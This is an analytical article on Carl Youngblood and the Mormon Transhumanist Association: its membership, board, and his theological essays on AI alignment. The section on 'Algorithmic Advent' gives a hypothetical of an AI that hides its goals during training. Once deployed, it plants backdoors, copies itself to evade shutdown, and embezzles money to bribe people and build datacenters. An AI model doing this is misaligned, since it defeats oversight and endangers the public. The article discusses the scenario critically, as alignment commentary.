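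The association had appointed regional leaders for Africa earlier in 2025. Its *Archive* lists Screven Usi of the Nairobi chapter as president, Samuel Osse of Yaoundé as vice president and Keneth Isabyre of Kampala as adviser. Usi also spoke in Abidjan, on digital identity. Youngblood came home convinced that the association could grow in Africa. Its chapters and officers there are some evidence for his view, but without membership figures by country it is hard to tell how many people they represent.

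### Members

According to Cannon's history, the association had 29 members in 2006 and passed 100 in 2010. The largest proportional increase came in 2012, when membership rose from 133 to 241 and the association held its first annual conference and launched a YouTube channel. Membership reached 631 in 2016 and was above 728 by January 2018. The latest figure is 1,268, from the Mormon Transhumanist Association's undated page *Humanity Transfigured*.

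These totals include basic members, who pay nothing and only have to support the Transhumanist Declaration and the Mormon Transhumanist Affirmation. Voting membership reached a record 51 under Ostler, about 7% of the total in January 2018. No later count of voting members is available.

The totals may also include many people who are no longer active. The association gained 96 members in 2017, which, added to the previous total of 631, gives 727, almost exactly what it reported at the end of the year. Hardly anyone seems to have left the rolls, so the figure is probably closer to a count of everyone who ever joined than of active members. On this measure, membership has roughly doubled since 2016, but it is unclear how much of the growth happened under Youngblood because there is no figure from around the time he took over.

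### Present officers and directors

Packer was still vice president in April 2022. By the end of April 2023, Matt Gardner, who teaches religion classes for Latter-day Saint teenagers in Lehi, Utah, had replaced her. He served until December 2025, when Youngblood announced Christiansen as his successor in *Steven Christiansen appointed Global Vice President & COO*. Christiansen was president of the Provo chapter, where attendance had grown under him, and he agreed to keep running it until someone else took over. Gardner stayed on as a counselor to the presidency, a title the church also uses.

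Christiansen had joined the board that May. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *2025 Director Election Results* (2025) lists him, Bradford and Joseph West as the new directors, and Packer, Hadfield and Spencer Cannon as the departing ones. Three seats would fit the new rules, with members filling one and the board two, but the announcement does not show which directors were chosen by the members and which by the board.

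Youngblood and Gardner (2024), in *2024 Director Election Results*, reported four winners that year instead of three: Caleb Jones, Hadfield, Dan Moore and N'guessan Kouassi. The extra seat was almost certainly Roselle Stevenson's. She had resigned in 2023, and Youngblood (2023), in *Board votes to fill vacancy at next election*, explained that the board would leave her seat empty until the regular election so that candidates had time to prepare. Her term ran to 2025, which would explain why Hadfield left after only one year.

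Based on these results, and assuming nobody else had resigned, the board in May 2025 consisted of Youngblood, Conor White-Sullivan and Dallin Bradford from 2023; Jones, Moore and Kouassi from 2024; and Christopher Bradford, West and Christiansen from 2025. The first three directors' terms were due to end in spring 2026. The outcome of that year's election cannot be established, so Youngblood may no longer be a director.

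His presidency does not depend on a board seat, and the association's website still lists him as president and CEO. The last dated announcements he signed with that title are from December 2025. Nothing since then points to a successor, so he most likely still held both offices in December 2026.

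## His essays and talks, including his view of AI alignment

Youngblood's fullest statement on artificial intelligence is "Algorithmic Advent", an essay about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue goals that match human intentions and welfare. *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of articles in the Latter-day Saint magazine Wayfare, dates it to 31 August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release. The essay's subtitle, "Great Expectations on the Verge of AGI", refers to artificial general intelligence, a machine that can learn any task people can.

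He also used the title *Algorithmic Advent* for the talk that opened the association's 2024 conference (Youngblood, 2024). He spent most of the 17 minutes on what the new tools could do, including writing a musical based on *Dune*, and had time for only one theological point. The essay gives the whole argument.

### The dog on the couch

In *Algorithmic Advent*, Youngblood explains the danger using his dog as an example. The dog knows the family doesn't want it on the couch and stays off while they are around, but they often find evidence that it gets on the couch when they are out. The family has changed how the dog behaves in front of them, but it still wants to be on the couch.

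An AI system could turn out the same way. While a lab trains it on many tasks, it learns that it succeeds more when it hides some of its goals. Once the lab gives it real responsibilities, Youngblood imagines it planting backdoors in the software that runs factories and power systems, leaving copies of itself on other servers in case someone turns it off, and embezzling money to bribe people and build its own datacenters. People might not notice until it was too late to stop it.

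The analogy captures a real weakness of training, which can only reward behavior that trainers can check. It is less accurate about where goals come from, because the dog wanted the couch before anyone trained it, whereas an AI system gets most of its goals from training. Developers therefore have more influence over those goals than a dog owner does over a dog's, although they may not know which goals they have produced.

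Youngblood also distinguishes a "hard takeoff", in which AI advances so fast that it escapes control before people have aligned it, from a "soft takeoff", in which they have time to learn how. These terms usually describe only the speed of progress. His definitions also include the outcome, which makes slow progress sound safer than it is, since people could have decades to align AI and still fail.

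### Whether a machine could have a mind

Youngblood argues that Mormonism rules out one reason some people doubt that AGI is possible, which is their belief that the human spirit has some property no material process can reproduce. Joseph Smith taught that spirit is itself matter, so people could in principle understand and eventually copy whatever produces human intelligence.

Fulda, Chaves and colleagues discussed this with Youngblood in *AI and the Future of Faith*, a panel that Wayfare published the following week. Tim Chaves, a software entrepreneur, suggested that spirit may be a kind of matter that people can't access in this life. Youngblood replied that this sounded like dualism, the belief that mind and matter are separate substances. But Chaves had accepted that there is only one substance and doubted only that we can access all of it. Scripture gives Chaves some support, because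 in the revelation where Smith denies that immaterial matter exists, he adds that only "purer eyes" can see spirit. Youngblood's materialism removes one reason to think AGI is impossible, but it doesn't show that a computer is enough to achieve it.

He then has to explain a verse stating that intelligence "was not created or made". He reads it alongside another passage, in which God "organized" intelligences before the world existed. On this reading, nobody creates intelligence from nothing, not even parents, who provide a body through which it can appear. A computer with the right software and training might be another such body.

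How well Youngblood's reading works depends on where souls come from. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *The redemption of artificial intelligence* (2015) describes several Latter-day Saint views on that question. His reading is a natural one if intelligence is a raw material that God forms into persons. But if each intelligence has always existed as an individual, a well-built computer would still need one to inhabit it, and engineers have no obvious way to bring that about.

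Youngblood (2025) was later more cautious in *What Is Intelligence?*, the talk he gave at the Church Office Building. He left open whether intelligence can truly emerge from silicon, and argued that intelligence is much more than reasoning and includes having a body, making choices, loving other people and imagining what does not yet exist.

### The Grand Council

The essay centers on an analogy with the Grand Council in Heaven. In the scriptural story, God forms spirit children and calls a council to decide how to "prove" them, that is, to find out whether they can become worthy of his trust. Lucifer proposes taking away their agency, which Youngblood compares to slavery. God rejects the proposal, and Christ supports God's plan and offers to play a crucial part in it.

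Youngblood draws two lessons. The first is that God wanted his children to grow up and become gods themselves, so he cultivated their agency instead of controlling them. The second is that he organized a world in which they could earn power little by little, instead of simply handing it to them. Youngblood suggests that people may soon be able to educate AI systems in the same way, as "a form of spiritual offspring". He ends by asking whether we will be loving mentors to them, deserve their trust, and give them the self-determination that he considers the right of all intelligent beings.

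This seems to conflict with the first part of the essay. If an AI system may be hiding its goals, a careful developer should avoid giving it agency. On the panel, Youngblood himself mentioned the story's most worrying detail, that God was willing to let a third of his children stop progressing because agency mattered so much. God could accept that loss because the rebels were no threat to him, but people who lost control of a third of their superintelligent systems might not survive.

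The essay's answer is that trust should come in stages. Youngblood develops this much further in the 2025 talk, where he describes the council's plan as a course between total control and unlimited freedom. He compares it to AI safety practices: building systems whose decisions people can understand, releasing them gradually, setting tests they must pass before they get more autonomy, and keeping the ability to step in. The limits would loosen as the systems earned trust. Cannon (2025), in *God, Humanity, and Artificial Intelligence*, supports the same approach from scripture, arguing that agency comes in degrees and can grow or shrink.

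Staged trust is a sensible answer, and the 2025 version is clearly better than the 2023 one. It still has trouble with the dog, which would pass any test it knew about. Developers mostly have to judge their systems by what they do, whereas God can presumably see what his children want. Staged trust therefore depends nearly entirely on the first item on Youngblood's list, understanding how the systems reach their decisions. He told the panel in 2023 that this research was still in its infancy. He could also have used the Latter-day Saint teaching that people forget their life with God when they are born, which makes it harder to behave well just for the examiner.

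Rosalynde Welch, the theologian on the panel, sympathized with the idea of nurturing AI agency and thought it might be wise to treat such systems generously, because people have often defined personhood too narrowly. But a being with agency can sin, and she could not see how Christ would save one that has no biological body and cannot die. Turning it off did not seem to her like the same kind of death. Latter-day Saints also perform saving ordinances, such as baptism, only in person.

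Youngblood replied that scripture describes some people who are transformed without experiencing death, and that change is a form of death. He agreed that an AI would need a body as rich as ours to be truly human, but thought it might have one inside a simulation. Welch answered that even God the Father once died, according to Smith's King Follett sermon, a main source of the belief that people can become gods. Youngblood's exceptions show that a person might avoid ordinary death, but they all involve people who already had biological bodies, so Welch's objection largely stands.

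Youngblood also spoke differently on the two occasions about whether AI could become divine. In 2023 he thought a fast-growing superintelligence might "merit the title of God", though he was not proposing to change allegiances and defined worship as imitating what is Christlike in others. In 2025 he endorsed Elder Gong's warning not to confuse AI with God, because divinity also requires virtues such as hope and mercy. He may have changed his mind or adapted to a more conservative audience. The two statements are compatible if the superintelligence he had in mind in 2023 was also good.

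### The New God Argument

Youngblood believes that people should be hopeful about alignment because others have probably solved it already. He bases this on the New God Argument, which Cannon formulated and developed with other founders. Cannon has revised it several times. Wójtowicz (2025), in *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument For Faith in God*, analyzed a recent version for a Polish philosophy journal, and Wójtowicz divides it into four parts. In plain words, they are:

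1. Humanity will not go extinct before it becomes superhuman.
2. Superhuman beings would have far more power to destroy, spread among many hands, so they would probably have to be more compassionate than we are to survive.
3. They would probably create many worlds like those in their own past, so they probably created ours.
4. Beings more compassionate than we are therefore probably created our world, and such beings may count as God.

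The third part takes its reasoning from the simulation argument. The second tries to rule out a cruel simulator, but it is weaker when one power controls everything, because such a power could survive without being kind. Cannon (2026), in *New God Argument Version 4.0*, made this issue more visible by naming alignment, decentralization and the "singleton" (a single ruling power) as parts of the compassion step. He also renamed the first part from the "Faith Assumption" to the "Courage Assumption", but insisted that its meaning had not changed. Cannon (2025), in *Marek Wójtowicz on the New God Argument*, had already answered the journal article, welcoming some of its suggestions but objecting that it misdescribed parts of his case.

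Youngblood's summary relies on the Great Filter and leaves out the created worlds. The Great Filter is the economist Robin Hanson's term for whatever prevents lifeless matter from turning into civilizations that spread through space. Since we see no such civilizations, at least one step must be very hard. That step could be behind us, like the origin of complex cells, or ahead of us, like avoiding nuclear war or misaligned AI. Youngblood argues that if nobody more advanced than us exists, every civilization like ours fails to pass the filter, and so will we. Anyone who expects humanity to succeed should therefore expect that others already have. Those others would resemble the Mormon God, an advanced being who obeys natural law, and heaven would be their community.

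But there may be no more advanced civilizations because hardly any have reached even our level. Youngblood concedes at the start of the passage that if only Earth has produced intelligent life, we can say little about our chances. A few lines later he claims that denying that more advanced civilizations exist amounts to predicting our own extinction, which doesn't follow if the hard part was reaching our level.

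Even if he is right that other civilizations have solved alignment, their success would show that the problem is solvable, which is worth knowing, but not that we are likely to solve it. Suppose N civilizations have reached our stage and each independently has a chance p of solving it. The chance that at least one has done so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If N is a million and p is one in 100,000, this comes to about 99.995%, but our own chance is still one in 100,000.

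Youngblood's other reason for hope is practical. He thinks that some things come true only if people believe in them, and that people who are certain of doom, or certain that God will rescue them, do less to improve the world. Even if failure seemed inevitable, he writes, we would do better to reject the idea, because accepting it would probably guarantee failure. This is a good argument against fatalism, but it isn't evidence that anyone else has survived. It also doesn't require optimism, since a person who puts the risk at 50% has good reason to work on it, so "courage" describes what he is recommending better than "faith" does.

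At a Mormon Transhumanist Association event, Youngblood and Joseph West answered a version of the question of why we don't see advanced civilizations if they exist. According to the association's summary, one of them suggested an ordinary astronomical explanation, that intelligence spreads outward from wherever it began, which may be very far away. The other proposed that advanced beings have been in contact all along through the experiences people call religious, but admitted that this is hard to test.

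### The singularity and merging with machines

Unlike many transhumanists, Youngblood does not look forward to the technological singularity. He reasons that if nobody can predict what comes after it, humanity will have lost control of its future. He considers that a failure because agency was the purpose of the plan in the Grand Council.

Youngblood is right to worry about losing control, but people may still be able to influence what they cannot predict. Parents cannot predict what their children will do with their freedom, and his own account of the council requires people to give AI systems some of that same freedom.

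He then considers two futures familiar from science fiction. In one, a kind superintelligence gives people endless bliss, and in the other, it wipes them out. He argues that whether people end up as "pets or prey", they stop progressing, which for a Latter-day Saint is a form of damnation. He concludes that people can keep their agency, and even their humanity, only by gradually merging with their machines.

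One panelist, Chaves, thought people would probably be "in a pretty okay place" with a superintelligence that honored their agency. Another contributor to Wayfare's forum on AI, Valerie Hudson, argued for pausing development. When the panel discussed the proposed six-month pause, Youngblood mentioned the objection that the least scrupulous developers would continue anyway, and added that nobody can uninvent a technology. He thought people had always had to build things and see what goes wrong before they could correct it. This method is risky for a system that, by his own account, might hide its faults until it is too late.

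Youngblood's theology contains another alternative. The God of the Grand Council is vastly more powerful than human beings, but he helps them become his equals rather than treating them as pets or prey. The New God Argument depends on beings like that. If they are possible, a superintelligence might help people grow without merging with them, so Youngblood has not shown that merging is the only way.

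In the essay, Youngblood defends merging mostly with examples from history. Fire let early humans cook, which fed larger brains, and clothing let them live in cold places. People who dislike the idea of cyborgs still wear glasses and are grateful when a pacemaker saves a grandparent. Law, religion and commerce are also technologies in Youngblood's broad sense, because they let people do together what they could not do alone. He adds that nobody can identify a moment in evolution when humans were ideally human, and that technology's purpose should be to heal and improve humanity by making people more like Christ.

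The comparison to glasses and pacemakers addresses the objection that merging with AI is unnatural. It doesn't address the danger the essay begins with, because glasses and pacemakers have no goals. Connecting a brain to a misaligned AI would give the AI more control over the person. Merging might preserve human agency once someone has solved alignment, but it cannot substitute for solving it. Merging would also have to keep pace with AI, which it could do only if AI improved slowly.

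Youngblood also hopes that technology may one day help people become more patient and loving. Fairchild, in *Charitable Cyborgs*, a book review in the same forum, objected to looking for a device or pill to speed up charity when scripture tells people to feed the hungry and visit prisoners. Youngblood answered in the comments on Wayfare that Mormon transhumanists care about everyday discipleship as well as the far future. Fairchild replied that he had been thinking of techno-optimists in general, and the exchange ended on good terms without settling whether a pill could make people charitable.

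### Readers who do not share the scriptures

A secular reader can accept a good deal of this, because neither the example of the dog and the couch nor the advice to extend an AI system's autonomy in stages depends on theology. The Grand Council adds no evidence for either, but it draws attention to what people would owe to the minds they create, a question that a parent would ask and that someone who thinks of AI only as a product probably would not.

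Youngblood's other work suggests how he might want outsiders to take the story. In "Demythologizing Mormonism" he draws on the theologian Paul Tillich, who held that myths get their power from their capacity to motivate and reveal rather than from historical accuracy. On this reading, the council is a story about raising beings who will one day be powerful, and it can be useful even to someone who doubts that it happened. But the essay also depends on some of the theology being literally true, because Youngblood's hope that "heavenly parents" can guide us through the arrival of AI makes little sense if they are only symbols.

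### Other essays and talks

In "Religion as Social Technology", which is also about religion's usefulness, Youngblood argues against the theory that religion declines as science advances. Following the sociologist Robert Bellah, he defines religion broadly, as systems of symbols that create powerful moods and motivations. By this definition, environmentalism can be religious, with its own original sin and apocalypse, and scientists cross into religion when they make claims about humanity's place in the cosmos. He concludes that religion is a tool that people can use for good or ill. This conclusion follows almost automatically from his definition, since hardly any movement lacks symbols and strong feelings, and it leaves open whether churches will keep their members.

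Youngblood applies a similar idea to government in his 2022 talk on blockchains. He traces the web from simple pages through social platforms to services that run on blockchains. He is most interested in decentralized autonomous organizations, groups that keep their rules and money in blockchain programs and usually vote with digital tokens. He thinks such groups might eventually grow into "digital nations", and connects them to early Mormon plans for ideal communities. But people can buy tokens, so unless a group limits this, the rich get more votes, which fits poorly with the Mormon ideal of a community in which nobody is poor.

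"Celestial Forensics" returns to the idea that people help bring about the resurrection of the dead. Cannon describes it as a devotional meditation on "quantum archeology", the speculative idea that future science could reconstruct dead people from the physical traces they left. "Redeeming our Past" adds a moral side to this duty. Youngblood uses the philosopher Walter Benjamin to argue that redeeming the dead also means recovering the histories of people who were oppressed and forgotten, work that can begin now without new physics.

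In his talk "Compassionate Obsolescence," Youngblood considers automation, lost jobs and addictive technology. In another talk, "Responding Prophetically to Technological Disruption," he argues that prophets are people who perceive injustice and move others to act, and that anyone can be one. In early 2025 he was a guest on the Faith Matters podcast episode *Can God Speak through AI?*, about when AI helps spiritual growth and when it becomes a shortcut that stunts it.

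Youngblood collected many of these previously scattered pieces on a blog, From the Depths, named after the opening of Psalm 130. Cannon (2026) announced it as "long-promised" on 9 February 2026 in *Carl Youngblood from the Depths*. The blog opened with more than a decade of articles, many of which began as conference talks, including "Algorithmic Advent" and "What Is Intelligence?".
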